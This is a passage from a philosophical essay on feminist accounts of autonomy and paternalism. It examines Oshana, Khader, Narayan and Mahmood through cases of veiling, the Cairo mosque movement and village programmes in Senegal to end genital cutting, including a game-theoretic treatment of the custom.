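For Oshana, autonomy is "de facto power and authority" over the choices that give a life its direction. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection, she argues that an autonomous person must be able to oversee the decisions, activities and relationships central to human life, have the right to do so, and have the power to act on that ability. Taliban Woman has neither the right nor the power, and approving of her situation doesn't give her either. If her husband takes the girls out of school, she will have no more say than a woman who hates the arrangement.

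On Oshana's account, therefore, the content of a person's wishes doesn't affect whether they are autonomous, whereas on Stoljar's early account a wish that rests on an oppressive norm can't be autonomous. Oshana writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". A released prisoner who would rather be back in his cell is autonomous as long as he stays out of it and can reason competently. So is a woman who longs to surrender to her husband's direction but runs her own life.

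A kind husband wouldn't make Taliban Woman autonomous either, because he could stop being kind whenever he liked. Stoljar illustrates the point with young African-American men who live where the police stop people arbitrarily. Even on days when nobody stops them, they lack practical control, because an officer could stop them.

In her chapter, Oshana applies the account beyond Afghanistan, to the American hotel maids, waitresses and nursing home aides whom Barbara Ehrenreich described in *Nickel and Dimed*. They do exhausting work for little pay and no security, and Oshana thinks such work deprives people of autonomy, because a woman who needs next week's wages can't easily refuse what her employer wants. Everyone depends on others to some extent, so Oshana suggests asking which important parts of a person's life are at risk, how hard she would have to fight to protect them, and what she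 could lose by fighting.

On this account, no conversation could make Taliban Woman autonomous, however much it sharpened her thinking. Money of her own or a right to custody would help even if she never questioned anything she had learned as a girl. So an adviser could promote her autonomy without asking her to examine her tradition, which gives an adviser who respects that tradition one less reason to object. But the tradition she accepts gives her husband this control, and the adviser would have to change an arrangement she wants to keep in order to give her power she hasn't asked for.

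### Whether accepting the life is enough

The opposing view is that Taliban Woman is autonomous if she has reflected on her life and accepts it. According to a review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* (2009) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he doesn't want to count traditional ways of life as non-autonomous by definition. She would pass his test if she thought critically about how she came to value her life and still felt at home in it, and Westlund's if she were ready to answer for her commitments.

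Oshana tries to show that her opponents really agree with her. She uses the example of Shakila, an eight-year-old Afghan girl. In 2010 a family abducted Shakila as compensation after her uncle ran off with a local leader's wife. This customary form of justice is known as *baad*. Shakila spent a year as a slave, beaten and underfed, before she escaped. Oshana doubts that Westlund would call her autonomous, and adds that it would have made no practical difference if Shakila had been older and had agreed.

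The example proves less than Oshana wants. Shakila was a child and agreed to nothing, so Westlund can explain her lack of autonomy without mentioning social conditions. The older girl who agrees would be the real test, but Oshana gives no argument for her verdict on that case.

The two sides may be answering different questions. Oshana's account concerns "global" autonomy, which is a person's condition over time, while most of her opponents ask about "local" autonomy, which is whether a particular choice or value is the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a slave could have local autonomy over particular wishes while lacking global autonomy. Similarly, Taliban Woman's acceptance of her life could be her own even though someone else controls that life. An adviser wondering whether to take her acceptance seriously needs to know whether it is her own, while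 a legislator writing a custody law needs to know whether she has control over her life.

### Equality and resistance

Christman objects that Oshana has built an egalitarian ideal into the definition of autonomy. If nobody can be autonomous under another person's domination, then autonomy requires a fairly equal society, and people who sincerely believe in hierarchy are wrong about autonomy by definition, whatever their reasons. He also asked Oshana in conversation whether her view implied that only feminists could be autonomous. She replied that it didn't, since a woman may reject feminism while leading a thoroughly self-governed life. That is a fair answer to his question, but it doesn't meet his objection, because her account still requires an autonomous woman to have a good deal of equality, even if she doesn't believe in it.

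Stoljar defends Oshana by reading her as claiming only that anyone committed to autonomy must also be committed to some form of egalitarianism, because nothing else secures practical control. On this reading, her claim doesn't imply that equality is objectively good. Oshana herself goes further, since she thinks people have a moral and legal right to autonomy. An adviser who tries to promote autonomy in her sense is also committed to equality, whether or not the client is.

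Meyers objects that some people direct their lives by resisting. She describes "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who flourish when they have social norms to fight. For Meyers, autonomy is the use of skills such as introspection, imagination, reasoning and resisting pressure to conform. A woman under the Taliban could have all of these skills. Benson makes a similar point with the Iranian human rights lawyer Shirin Ebadi, who spoke for herself despite grave injustice. The same restrictions may have left many other Iranian women passive and unsure of their right to speak, and he thinks a useful account of autonomy has to distinguish Ebadi from them.

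Oshana can reply that having to fight for ordinary control over one's life is itself a loss, which is why she asks what people sacrifice in the fight. This seems true, and Ebadi would presumably have preferred not to need the courage. But if we say only that both Ebadi and a woman too frightened to speak lack autonomy, we leave out the difference between them that most people would notice first. Oshana's own chapter includes a similar case, that of Ayaan Hirsi Ali, who grew up in a strict Somali Muslim family, mostly in Kenya. She fled to the Netherlands at twenty-two because she feared that others would always make her decisions, as if she were a minor. Oshana says Hirsi Ali had no autonomy in Kenya, yet planning an escape is a striking way to direct one's life.

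### Which accounts Khader attacks

Feminists disagree about which cases show autonomy, so arguments from cases tend not to settle the question. Some regard a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana thinks racism has reduced that person's autonomy. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, therefore proposes testing each account instead by what would happen if people used it for the purposes feminists have in mind.

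Khader argues against any feminist account on which autonomy consists, wholly or partly, in better social conditions than oppressed people actually have. Oshana's is the clearest example. Stoljar's later view (2014) is another, because it requires that a person be able to break oppressive norms without ending up worse off. Khader also includes Mackenzie's three-dimensional account, since opportunities are part of it, and Maud Gauthier-Chung's, on which the autonomy that matters in politics consists entirely of equal access to opportunities for well-being.

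Khader's criticism does not apply to most relational accounts, despite the paper's title. She does not object to the claims that relationships help people learn to reflect or that an autonomous person can care deeply about others. She also exempts Westlund's account, because a disposition to answer critics is a fact about the woman herself and not about her society. She uses "relational autonomy" in the title because Oshana and some others reserve the phrase for accounts like their own.

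According to Khader, feminists want the concept of autonomy to serve two purposes. One is to describe a character worth having, since autonomous women are more likely to question their oppression and to notice attempts to dominate them. The other is to limit paternalism. Khader doesn't think non-interference is valuable in itself, but she worries that people who override oppressed women's choices often make things worse. Restrictions on beauty treatments, for example, might weaken sexist expectations in general but deprive disabled women of one way to resist being seen as sexless. They might also encourage the idea that women are too silly to decide such matters. The women affected often notice these harms before anyone else.

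### An ideal that could hurt the people who followed it

Nobody can work out how to behave just from a list of the opportunities a good society would provide. Khader argues that such a list yields an ideal of character only if one adds that an autonomous person takes those opportunities. A woman who doesn't have them then gets either no guidance or the advice to act as though she had them.

Khader's main example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. The people she works with expect her to keep a certain figure, straighten her hair, wear expensive clothes and never seem aggressive. If she complies, she may get better cases and promotions, but she does nothing to change these expectations and may strengthen them. If she refuses, she opposes them but harms her career.

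If autonomy requires opportunities for what her society already counts as success, Lydia acts autonomously by straightening her hair and being agreeable. Feminists would then have to praise this as a virtue that opposes oppression. If autonomy requires equality, as it does for Oshana, Lydia should behave as if her colleagues already treated her as an equal, and bear the consequences. Khader doubts this would even help other women, because oppressive norms usually change only when many people challenge them together. In other situations, the same advice could do much more damage. A woman who reports sexual harassment as though nobody would retaliate may lose her job, and Taliban Woman would face punishment if she travelled as though she were free to.

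This is a good argument against offering Oshana's conditions as a model for personal conduct. But Oshana mostly describes autonomy as depending on laws, money and other people, and she can recommend it as a goal for institutions without telling any particular woman to live as if they had already reached it. Following the ideal could also mean working for better conditions without pretending that they exist, as Lydia would if she and her colleagues asked their firm to stop judging lawyers by their looks. Khader could still object that this leaves the victims of oppression to do the work of ending it, which is a real problem but a less serious one than recommending self-harm.

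### Who may interfere

Khader's argument about paternalism is harder to answer. The usual objection to overriding an adult's choices is that she is autonomous. If autonomy includes living under decent social conditions, oppressed people have less of it by definition, so they seem to have a weaker claim to run their own lives than the people who dominate them.

Khader takes an example from Oshana of two women who come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process. One lives in a society that offers no way out of that role, so on accounts like Oshana's she may be less autonomous than the other. If autonomy is what protects people from interference, she also has less protection, although she reasons just as well. Oshana also writes in her chapter that most tenured academics like herself are autonomous, whereas the hotel maid's work deprives her of autonomy. Few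 people would conclude that it is more acceptable to overrule the maid than the professor.

Accounts of this kind can also make coercion look like a way of providing autonomy. Some opportunities are hard to secure without compulsion. Khader's example is the opportunity not to catch rubella, which compulsory vaccination best secures. Clare Chambers, a political philosopher, has similarly defended a ban on breast implants as a way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts. Oshana accepts part of this conclusion, and Khader quotes her as saying that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a competent person's autonomy.

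Khader also thinks that these accounts obscure what people lose through such measures. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy straightening her hair, and a new rule forbids it. She loses something she cares about. She may also become confused about what she wants, because habits that once helped her career, and that still seem decent to her, now bring disapproval. But if opportunities and self-government are parts of a single good, a reformer can say that Lydia's new opportunities make up for the choice she lost, so her autonomy has grown overall. A reformer who didn't count this as a loss would have little reason to look for a gentler way of changing the norm.

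### Whether lacking autonomy permits interference

Oshana replies that unjust conditions take away people's autonomy, and concepts don't. Khader answers that when several accounts are reasonable, philosophers should consider what people are likely to do with them. She quotes a 2018 collection on autonomy, whose editors report that some people take relational accounts to mean that women's "bad" choices don't deserve respect. This shows that some people draw the inference, but not that they would interfere less if philosophers had defined autonomy differently.

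Taliban Woman's lack of autonomy is a poor reason for someone else to take charge of her life. On Oshana's account, she isn't autonomous because other people control her life, and a rescuer who took over from them would leave her no better off in that respect. Her situation is a reason to restrain the men who control her, and it gives no reason to doubt her judgement.

Holroyd's argument, discussed earlier in connection with Mrs H's refusal of treatment, also applies here: a definition of autonomy that includes social relationships can't be used to determine who deserves protection from paternalism. Someone who accepts this can either reject accounts like Oshana's, as Khader does, or keep such an account and decide on other grounds who may interfere with whom.

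The defenders of these accounts mostly take the second course. Mackenzie says that rationality, not autonomy, entitles people to freedom from coercive paternalism. Stoljar appeals to harm, and Oshana sometimes appeals to negative freedom, or freedom from interference by others. A woman could therefore lack autonomy in Oshana's sense and still have every right to make her own decisions.

Khader finds these repairs ad hoc. Liberals usually object to harm and interference because these stop people from living autonomous lives, so the substitutes tend to lead back to autonomy. She also asks what anyone gains by calling social conditions "autonomy" when the word "opportunity" is available. This is probably her best point. A critic of the Taliban can say that the regime harms women by denying them opportunities, without judging how autonomous they are. Oshana might answer that "opportunity" leaves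 out the most disturbing fact about Taliban Woman's life, that someone else runs it, but the word "domination" would cover that.

Stoljar also replies that autonomy requires only the freedom to break oppressive norms, so feminists should offer women options but not force anyone to use them. This is sensible as policy. Khader objects that Stoljar seems to value the options because they make a certain kind of life possible, which makes it unclear why merely having them should be enough. The usual reason for not forcing people is respect for their autonomy, but Stoljar's account has already redefined autonomy.

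Mackenzie can say that self-governance and opportunity are separate dimensions, so more of one needn't make up for less of the other. Khader replies that Mackenzie still has to explain why self-governance should take priority when the two conflict. She also imagines a girl whom sexism has kept out of an advanced maths class but who ends up taking it because she got the room number wrong. Khader says that, on an account like Mackenzie's, the girl has exercised her autonomy by accident. The example is less damaging than it looks, because Mackenzie can say that the girl never chose the class, so she gained an opportunity but didn't govern herself in taking it.

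### Adaptive preferences as lost well-being

Khader still needs to explain what is wrong when a woman accepts terrible conditions. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, which Meyers summarises in her chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection, Khader treats an adaptive preference as a matter of lost well-being, not lost autonomy. She starts from a minimal idea of flourishing that includes only basic human needs and that people from many cultures can accept. If a woman's way of life leaves her below this level, there is reason to suspect that her preference for it is adaptive, even if she holds it autonomously.

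The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the case of Vasanti, whose husband abused her. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who has written about poor working women in India, reports that Vasanti thought the abuse painful and bad but "a part of women's lot in life". On most accounts of autonomy, an adviser would have to find out whether this acceptance was really hers, perhaps by asking how she came to it. On Khader's view, an adviser can start with her injuries and her safety. Vasanti has already said that the abuse is bad, and the adviser doesn't have to think of her as unable to make her own decisions.

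At this stage, Khader allows the adviser only to suspect that the woman has an adaptive preference, and the adviser has to confirm or drop that suspicion by talking with her. One woman may stay with a violent husband because she thinks all husbands are violent, and another because she is saving up to leave. Meyers approves of this caution because theories that build adaptive preferences into autonomy rely on the assumption that philosophers already know which behaviour expresses such preferences.

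An adviser who promotes autonomy and one who respects tradition could both accept much of this, because few traditions regard hunger or injury as good for the person who suffers it. They would disagree again about what counts as a basic need. Suppose Taliban Woman is well fed and healthy and has a gentle husband. If an adviser counts free movement and a say in her daughters' schooling as basic needs, he is judging her life by a standard that she rejects and that people from many cultures may not share. If he leaves them out, he has no grounds for calling her preference adaptive.

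Khader could still call Taliban Woman's society oppressive, because she thinks oppression is a relation between social groups and that individuals can do fairly well under it. She would also have the adviser discuss the list of needs with Taliban Woman. But Taliban Woman would be answering in a place where any show of independence brings punishment. Before the adviser could learn much from her answers, he would need to find somewhere she could safely disagree with her husband, and she may need her husband's permission to go there.

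## Women who veil in a Sufi community in India and in Cairo's mosque movement

Oshana's verdict on Taliban Woman did not depend on what the woman thought of her burqa. The women of the Pirzadas, a Sufi Muslim community in India, live in purdah, or relative seclusion at home, and veil when they go out. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, uses their many opinions about veiling to show how little they resemble the veiled women whom outsiders tend to imagine.

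Many of the women in the Sufi community complain that the burqa makes them giddy and faint in hot weather, and that they trip into drains because they can't see properly. They joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. Seclusion has also limited their education and keeps them from shopping or visiting relatives freely. They call themselves "frogs in a well" because they know so little about what goes on around them.

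But they also gain from veiling. Their family elders approve of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the women see it as a sign of their superior standing among Muslim women. Many regard the burqa as part of who they are and would feel worse without it. A woman in a hurry can also throw it over the old clothes she wears for housework. She can tell her husband she is going to the bazaar and go to the cinema instead, and he won't recognise her if he passes her in the street. The women also depend partly on income from a shrine, and Khader notes that this income would suffer if they no longer looked pure. So a woman may have a strong reason to veil even if she doesn't think it right.

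Narayan says that outsiders usually picture a woman who veils as either a "prisoner of patriarchy", who veils only because someone forces her to, or a "dupe of patriarchy", who veils because she believes everything her culture has taught her. Outsiders who picture a prisoner assume that she feels exactly as they would, while those who picture a dupe assume that she is nothing like them. Both groups expect all veiled women to feel the same.

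Narayan thinks most of the Sufi women are "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase Deniz Kandiyoti made famous. They want some of what their community offers, but they lack the power to refuse the rest. A woman puts up with the heat and other discomforts of veiling to keep her good name. Narayan thinks some women in India accept arranged marriages in the same way. She knew women who gave in to strong family pressure, and she judged that some of them had a clear and realistic idea of what they were agreeing to.

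The complaints support this reading, since a woman who believed everything she had learned about the veil would be unlikely to compare herself to a water buffalo. The gains are harder to assess, because only someone who already thinks seclusion makes women better can enjoy the higher standing it brings. The norm has therefore helped make the bargain attractive. A woman who has seen little of life outside her home also can't easily judge what she is giving up, though the remark about frogs suggests the Pirzada women know this.

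### A minimal standard of autonomy

Narayan is mainly concerned with what the state may do. She proposes a minimal standard of autonomy in reply to some people who think the state may ban practices like veiling because women under so much pressure aren't really choosing. By her standard, a choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult, with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment, and nobody is literally coercing her. A woman can meet this standard under considerable social pressure, and even if she has only one morally acceptable option.

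One of Narayan's reasons is that police who make women unveil are no less frightening than police who make them veil. She asks readers to imagine officers chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while they scrub their faces.

She also worries about liberal feminists' frequent argument that others should respect a woman's choices because she made them autonomously. If liberal feminists then set a high standard for autonomy, many choices of women from other cultures will fail it, and they will have given no other reason to respect those choices. Officials can't easily measure autonomy either. Two women in identical burqas may differ greatly in how much veiling means to them and how hard their families pressure them, so a ruling on the whole practice would be wrong about one of them. A ban also takes away liberty women have now for the sake of autonomy they may never gain.

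Narayan still supports state action to protect women from people who force them to follow a practice. She also wants the state to improve women's access to education and jobs, which would make it easier for them to think about a practice and to change or refuse it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a standard like this may suit relations between citizens and the state, but objects that it overlooks the complex effects of gender norms. The Deferential Wife easily meets the standard. The woman whose husband has convinced her that she is going mad probably meets it too, because her reasoning is intact and he hasn't threatened her. A court should treat both women as entitled to run their own lives, since otherwise a judge would have to do it for them. But a counsellor who used the same standard would conclude that neither woman had a problem with autonomy, and would miss what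 was most troubling about their marriages.

The difference between pressure and coercion matters a great deal, even to a court. A father might tell his adult daughter that she will have to live somewhere else if she stops veiling. If she has no income, this threat may be as effective as locking the door. Officials who call such threats coercion will have to intervene in many devout families, but if they call them pressure, they will leave some women with no real way to refuse.

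Narayan's idea of a bundle is more useful to an adviser than her standard. The woman who asked for help in accepting an arranged marriage could say which parts she wants and which she would rather drop. Perhaps she wants her parents' blessing and likes the man, but doesn't want to give up her job. The adviser could help her work out what she can negotiate and which aunt might speak up for her. Both kinds of adviser could have this conversation, because it gives her more say in her life without requiring her to judge the custom. But it assumes she sees the marriage as a bargain.

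### Learning to be shy

Many women in Cairo's mosque movement would give a different kind of reason for veiling. *Politics of Piety* (Mahmood, 2005) describes fieldwork from 1995 to 1997 with women who met in mosques to teach one another scripture and pious conduct. The lessons had begun in private homes some decades earlier. By the time Mahmood arrived, almost every neighbourhood in the city had them, and a popular teacher could attract five hundred women. Egyptian women had never before taught Islam publicly in such numbers, although the Islam they taught places women under men's authority. Mahmood came from Pakistan's feminist left and admits that the movement's practices often repelled her.

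Mahmood spent time with four working women who read the Quran together. One of them, Amal, was outspoken and confident. When the group reached a verse in which a woman walks shyly towards Moses, Amal said she used to think acting shy would be hypocritical because she didn't feel shy. But the verse had convinced her that *al-haya* (shyness or modesty) was a good deed, so if she lacked it she had to create it. She said that if a woman keeps acting shyly, the feeling eventually "imprints itself on your inside".

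Her friend Nama said the veil worked the same way. At first a woman finds it embarrassing, and people tell her she looks older and will never find a husband. She has to wear it anyway because God commands it. In time she learns to feel shy without it, and taking it off makes her whole being uncomfortable.

Mahmood compares this to Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them. For Amal and Nama, a woman becomes modest by wearing the veil, and wearing it is part of being modest, so it isn't just a sign of modesty that she could give up once she had become modest. Other Egyptians disagreed. Muhammad Said Ashmawi, a former chief justice of a criminal court, wanted women to be modest as much as Nama did, but he argued that modesty means keeping away from sinful desires and requires no particular clothes.

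Amal didn't become meek. According to Mahmood, she had learned to be outspoken in a way that met Islamic standards of reserve.

### Agency without resistance

Feminist scholars had mostly looked for women's agency, or capacity to act, in their resistance to men's power. Janice Boddy, for example, interpreted a women's healing cult in Sudan partly as a way to limit male domination. Mahmood objects that this approach assumes everyone wants to be free from subordination. She thinks people also exercise agency when they try to live up to a norm. Her example is a pianist who can play well only because she submitted to painful practice and to her teachers' authority.

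The comparison is helpful but a little too kind to the mosque movement, because a pianist can give up her lessons without thinking she has disobeyed God. Mahmood's story of Abir is better evidence. Abir was a thirty-year-old mother of three who had worn short skirts as a girl and had become devout only in the last several years. Her husband, Jamal, was a lawyer who hoped to rise socially and wanted a stylish wife. He was dismayed when she began to cover her face, and again when she enrolled in a two-year course to become a religious teacher.

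Jamal mocked her for being backward, told her that a Muslim wife should obey, and threatened to marry a second wife. He once made this threat in front of her family, an hour after he had kept watching television when she asked him to lead the evening prayer. She asked why he didn't first attend to what he owed God. She prayed for him to his face, and on Fridays she sometimes played recorded sermons about hell at full volume. He kept objecting to the course, but less than before. He also began to pray more, and stopped drinking and watching pornographic films at home.

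Mahmood thinks that calling this a wife's rebellion, as an adviser might, misses what Abir was trying to do. Abir objected to Jamal's impiety and to his interference with what she saw as her duty to God, not to his authority over her. She could win arguments with him because she had mastered a tradition that ranked her below him.

An adviser who respected tradition would also have found Abir's case awkward. Most of the movement's teachers thought a wife's duty to obey her husband came before preaching, so they would not have approved of her taking the course. Her husband, Jamal, used the same rule against her, but he wanted her to be less traditional. The adviser would have had to decide whether respecting her tradition meant supporting her or the rule she was breaking.

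### The self that steps back

Mahmood also criticises procedural accounts of autonomy. She discusses Christman's example of someone who freely chooses to be another person's slave, a choice that can pass his test. Mahmood says such a test assumes that people can distinguish what they truly want from what society tells them to want. But Amal was using a social norm to give herself a desire she didn't yet have, rather than checking whether shyness was among her true desires.

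Mahmood extends this criticism to Charles Taylor and to feminist critics of atomism such as Seyla Benhabib. They recognise that society forms people, but they still want each person to be able to step back from her social roles and work out which aims are her own. Mahmood argues that the self that steps back is also a product of social norms.

Christman has a better defence than Mahmood allows, because neither version of his test requires a self that society has never influenced. Amal developed her shyness on purpose and was pleased with the result, so she would pass both easily.

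Mahmood could reply that this proves little, because the training produced the woman who is pleased. Critics of procedural accounts say much the same about oppressive upbringings, and some conclude that women raised this way aren't autonomous. Mahmood doesn't, because she thinks everyone is in this position. Someone who finds it natural to ask whether she really wants what her parents want also learned from other people to ask that.

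An adviser therefore has good reason not to regard stepping back as neutral. A client who has spent years learning to measure herself against God's commands may find it as artificial as Amal first found acting shy. But that doesn't mean she can't do it or that it would be bad for her. The Cairo women already reflect a great deal. Amal noticed that her conduct didn't match her feelings, worried that she was a hypocrite, and then changed her mind. She could also explain her reasons, like the fundamentalist woman whom Westlund counts as autonomous because she is prepared to answer her critics. But Amal was asking how to live up to the norm, and some autonomy theorists would want her to ask whether the norm was a good one.

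Mahmood doesn't claim that the women are autonomous. Some liberals have told her that they must be, because they pursue piety despite opposition, but she rejects this defence. She thinks their agency comes from the tradition that formed them and doesn't belong to them as individuals. Her work therefore offers a reason to doubt that a life has to be autonomous to be worth living, which is close to Galston's view, rather than another relational account of autonomy.

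### Whether Mahmood leaves any ground for judging domination

In *Preface to the 2012 Edition*, Mahmood (2012) reports that some feminists condemned her book for ignoring the difference between women who uphold patriarchal norms and women who fight them. Others complained that she avoided politics or failed to denounce the mosque movement. A critic may wonder how anyone could object to a norm that subordinates women if every self is a product of norms and obeying a norm shows as much agency as resisting it.

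Mahmood expected this question and said she wasn't asking anyone to give up criticism. She thought critics should be willing to let an encounter with other people change their views. She also said it wasn't for outsiders to ask how the movement's gender hierarchy should change, because reforms imposed from outside are likely to do more harm than the practices they replace. In her view, the American feminist campaign against the Taliban had reduced Afghan women's suffering to the burqa and helped the Bush administration justify its war. She therefore wanted scholars to keep understanding a practice separate from judging it politically. In the 2012 preface she added that she wasn't calling the women's programme good or recommending it to anyone.

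This is a reasonable rule for an anthropologist, but advisers can't always put off judgement. At one mosque lesson, a woman asked the teacher, Hajja Asma, what a wife should do about a husband who drank, committed adultery or refused to pray. Asma said the wife should cry in front of him, then stop eating with him, and finally stop sleeping with him. If she was certain she had tried everything, she could demand a divorce. Some of the women gasped, because divorce was hard to obtain and a divorced woman could expect hardship and scorn. Most of the other teachers advised wives to stay with such a husband and watch their own conduct.

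Asma added that if a husband was merely harsh or rough-tempered, his wife should be patient. In Mahmood's explanation, a harsh husband wrongs his wife, but a sinful one can make it impossible for her to do her duty to God, which comes before her own comfort. This makes Asma's advice intelligible, but an adviser still needs to know whether it is good advice for a woman whose husband terrifies her. Khader's list of basic needs would give the adviser a reason to reject it. Mahmood's critics are right that she doesn't provide one.

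According to a hostile review in Middle East Quarterly, Mahmood tells readers almost nothing about the women's personal circumstances. That is unfair to the pages on Abir, but Mahmood says much less about Nama, who was in her early thirties and single. Nama explains clearly why she veils, but readers don't learn what her family would have done if she had stopped, which they would need to know to judge whether anyone dominated her.

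### How an adviser could confuse them

The women Narayan describes mostly talk about the drawbacks and benefits of veiling, whereas those Mahmood describes mostly talk about the kind of person they are trying to become. These two kinds of reasons are easy to confuse. Mahmood cites a survey in which most of the veiled university students interviewed in Cairo said they had started veiling out of piety, but the sociologist Sherifa Zuhur concluded that their real motives were the social and economic benefits. Zuhur may have been right about some of them, but she assumed that their stated reason hid a practical trade-off.

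An adviser could make the same mistake with Nama. Hearing that the veil embarrasses women at first, he might suggest that she wear it only when her relatives visit. A Pirzada woman might be delighted with this advice if nobody outside the family would find out. It wouldn't help Nama, because she needs to wear the veil to become the person she wants to be, just as someone learning the piano needs to play it rather than be given a recording.

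An adviser who has read and admired Mahmood is just as likely to make the opposite mistake. When a Pirzada woman complains about tripping into drains, he might say that discomfort builds character and suggest that she speak to a religious teacher. She may only have wanted a veil she could see through, or help persuading her father-in-law to let her study.

The same woman may also reason in both ways. Mahmood's friend Nadia, who taught children to recite the Quran, advised an unmarried friend to consider a proposal from a man who already had a wife. Nadia didn't think this ideal, but she had married only at thirty-four and knew how badly people treated single women. This was bargaining, and quite hard-headed. But when Mahmood asked how she had coped with being single, Nadia talked about *sabr*, or patient endurance. She said that a person should practise it because it is right, even when she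 is happy, and that the courage it brings is only a secondary result. (Sana, a secular friend of Mahmood's who was also single, thought *sabr* was a passive response and preferred to build up her self-esteem.)

People's reasons can also change. After the book came out, a martial arts teacher wrote to Mahmood that his students start tae kwon do for reasons such as getting stronger or learning self-defence, and that some later come to value it for itself. Similarly, a woman who starts veiling to please her mother-in-law may come to feel undressed without a veil, and an adviser who considers only her first reason will misunderstand her.

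An adviser could ask a woman whether she would still veil if nobody else minded either way. A Pirzada woman might say she would leave the burqa at home on hot days, while Nama would presumably wear her veil anyway. Both kinds of adviser could ask this, because the question is about the woman's reasons and doesn't require her to judge her tradition.

If a client like Amal wanted help in becoming shyer, an adviser who respected her tradition would help her practise, while one who wanted to promote her autonomy would hesitate. The practice is meant to change what she wants, and if it works too well, she may find it harder to object to anything later. Amal remained outspoken, so this needn't happen, but neither the adviser nor the client can be sure at the start that it won't.

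## Village programmes to end genital cutting in Senegal

A mother in a Senegalese village who would rather not have her daughter cut has to consider other families as well as her own, because the girl may one day want to marry one of their sons. This makes her position different from that of a Pirzada woman who is tired of her burqa and can bargain with her own family.

Female genital cutting means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It has no known health benefits, and it can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and complications in childbirth, some of them fatal. Many campaigners call it mutilation. Molly Melching, who founded the Senegalese organisation Tostan, told UNFPA, the United Nations population agency, that she finds the word too accusatory, because mothers do it so that their daughters can marry and belong.

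Girls hardly ever have a say in whether they are cut. In Kolda, a poor region in southern Senegal, families usually cut their daughters before they turn five, according to *The Tostan program* (Diop, Faye and colleagues, 2004). This case therefore involves the mother's autonomy but the daughter's body, a problem the veil did not raise.

### A custom no family can drop alone

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained cutting as a convention, like driving on the right. (Infibulation is the harshest form, in which the cutter closes most of the wound.) Once women believe that men won't marry an uncut woman, and men believe that an uncut wife will be unfaithful, loving parents have a reason to cut their daughters whatever they think of the custom.

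Economists later modelled this as a simple game. In the version Efferson, Vogt and colleagues give in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, families meet at random to consider a match, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. Suppose a hundred families marry among themselves, a family gains 10 points from a marriage, and a family that cuts loses 4 points for the daughter's pain and danger. Their average scores would be as follows:

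| Families that have stopped | Points for a family that stops | Points for a family that cuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, if it stops alone | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 10 | −4, if it cuts alone |

Every family would rather be in the bottom row than the top one, but a family that stops cutting alone drops from 6 points to 0. If more than thirty families stop together, the others do better by joining them. In general, stopping becomes the better choice when the share of families still cutting falls below (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*), where *b* is the number of points a family gains from a marriage and *c* is the number it loses by cutting. Here that threshold is 14/20, or 70 percent.

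If forty families stopped cutting but left their children's marriages to chance, they would at first be worse off than when everyone cut, with 4 points instead of 6. They can avoid this by marrying their children to one another. Chinese opponents of footbinding did so around 1900, when parents joined societies and pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one conservative rural area, footbinding fell from 99 percent in 1889 to zero in 1919. Mackie proposed similar pledges for Africa. But the anthropologist Hill Gates found that hardly any of the Chinese women she surveyed remembered hearing the campaign's arguments. She thinks footbinding declined because factory goods replaced what girls with bound feet could make at home.

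Reflection can change what a mother wants, but not the payoffs in the table. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students in which 60 percent of the women wanted to abolish cutting and 66 percent planned to have it done to their daughters, so some must have held both views. On most procedural accounts, such a woman could be fully autonomous, since she has reflected and chosen the better of two bad options. An agreement with other families can add a third option that her reflection can't, a daughter who is both uncut and married.

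So an adviser who sees this mother alone can do little for her by asking what she really wants. He would help her more by introducing her to other parents with the same doubts. Mackie suggests in *Female Genital Cutting*, a later chapter, that one family in a village of a hundred can't safely stop, while a hundred families in a city of ten thousand can. The proportion is the same, so the hundred families can stop safely only if they can find each other.

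### Classes, visits and a declaration

Tostan, whose name means "breakthrough" in Wolof, did not know of this theory when its first villages made their pledges. Mackie describes its programme as basic education, mostly for women, taught in six modules over eighteen months. Village facilitators taught problem-solving, hygiene, child health and how to manage small projects, as well as reading and arithmetic.

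In Malicounda, a village of about 3,000 people, thirty-nine participants went on to a seventh module, on women's health. Their facilitator was from the Wolof, an ethnic group that doesn't practise cutting. When the facilitator raised the subject, the women refused to take part and started talking among themselves in Bambara. After several days they agreed to compare experiences, and they worked out that cutting had caused problems that each had blamed on something else. A former cutter from a nearby village told them she had stopped cutting thirty years before, after almost losing her own daughter. The imam ruled that Islam didn't require cutting, and revealed that he had left his own daughters uncut.

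The women could choose any village project or none, and they chose to end cutting. They persuaded their husbands and the village's leaders, and in July 1997 Malicounda announced its decision publicly.

People in Keur Simbara, a much smaller village, said they couldn't stop cutting without consulting their relatives in ten other villages. Two men, one of them a 66-year-old imam who had taken the classes, spent eight weeks going from village to village, at first afraid that people would chase them out. In February 1998, delegates from thirteen villages, representing 8,000 people, jointly declared that they would stop. This is good evidence for the convention theory, because the people of Keur Simbara acted as if their choice depended on the families they married into. A village head elsewhere gave Diop and colleagues the same reason for not stopping alone: "Our girls would risk not finding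 a husband in the other village".

*Communities Changing Social Norms to End Female Genital Cutting in West Africa* reports that 5,315 Senegalese communities had taken part in such declarations by 2011.

### What the evaluation found

The main test of the programme is a study of a shorter version in Kolda, Diop and Askew's *The effectiveness of a community-based education program on abandoning female genital mutilation/cutting* (2009), published some years after the fieldwork. Ninety villages received the classes. The researchers compared twenty of them with twenty villages of similar size and ethnicity, in another part of the region, that had no classes. Assignment to the two groups was not random, so the study was only quasi-experimental.

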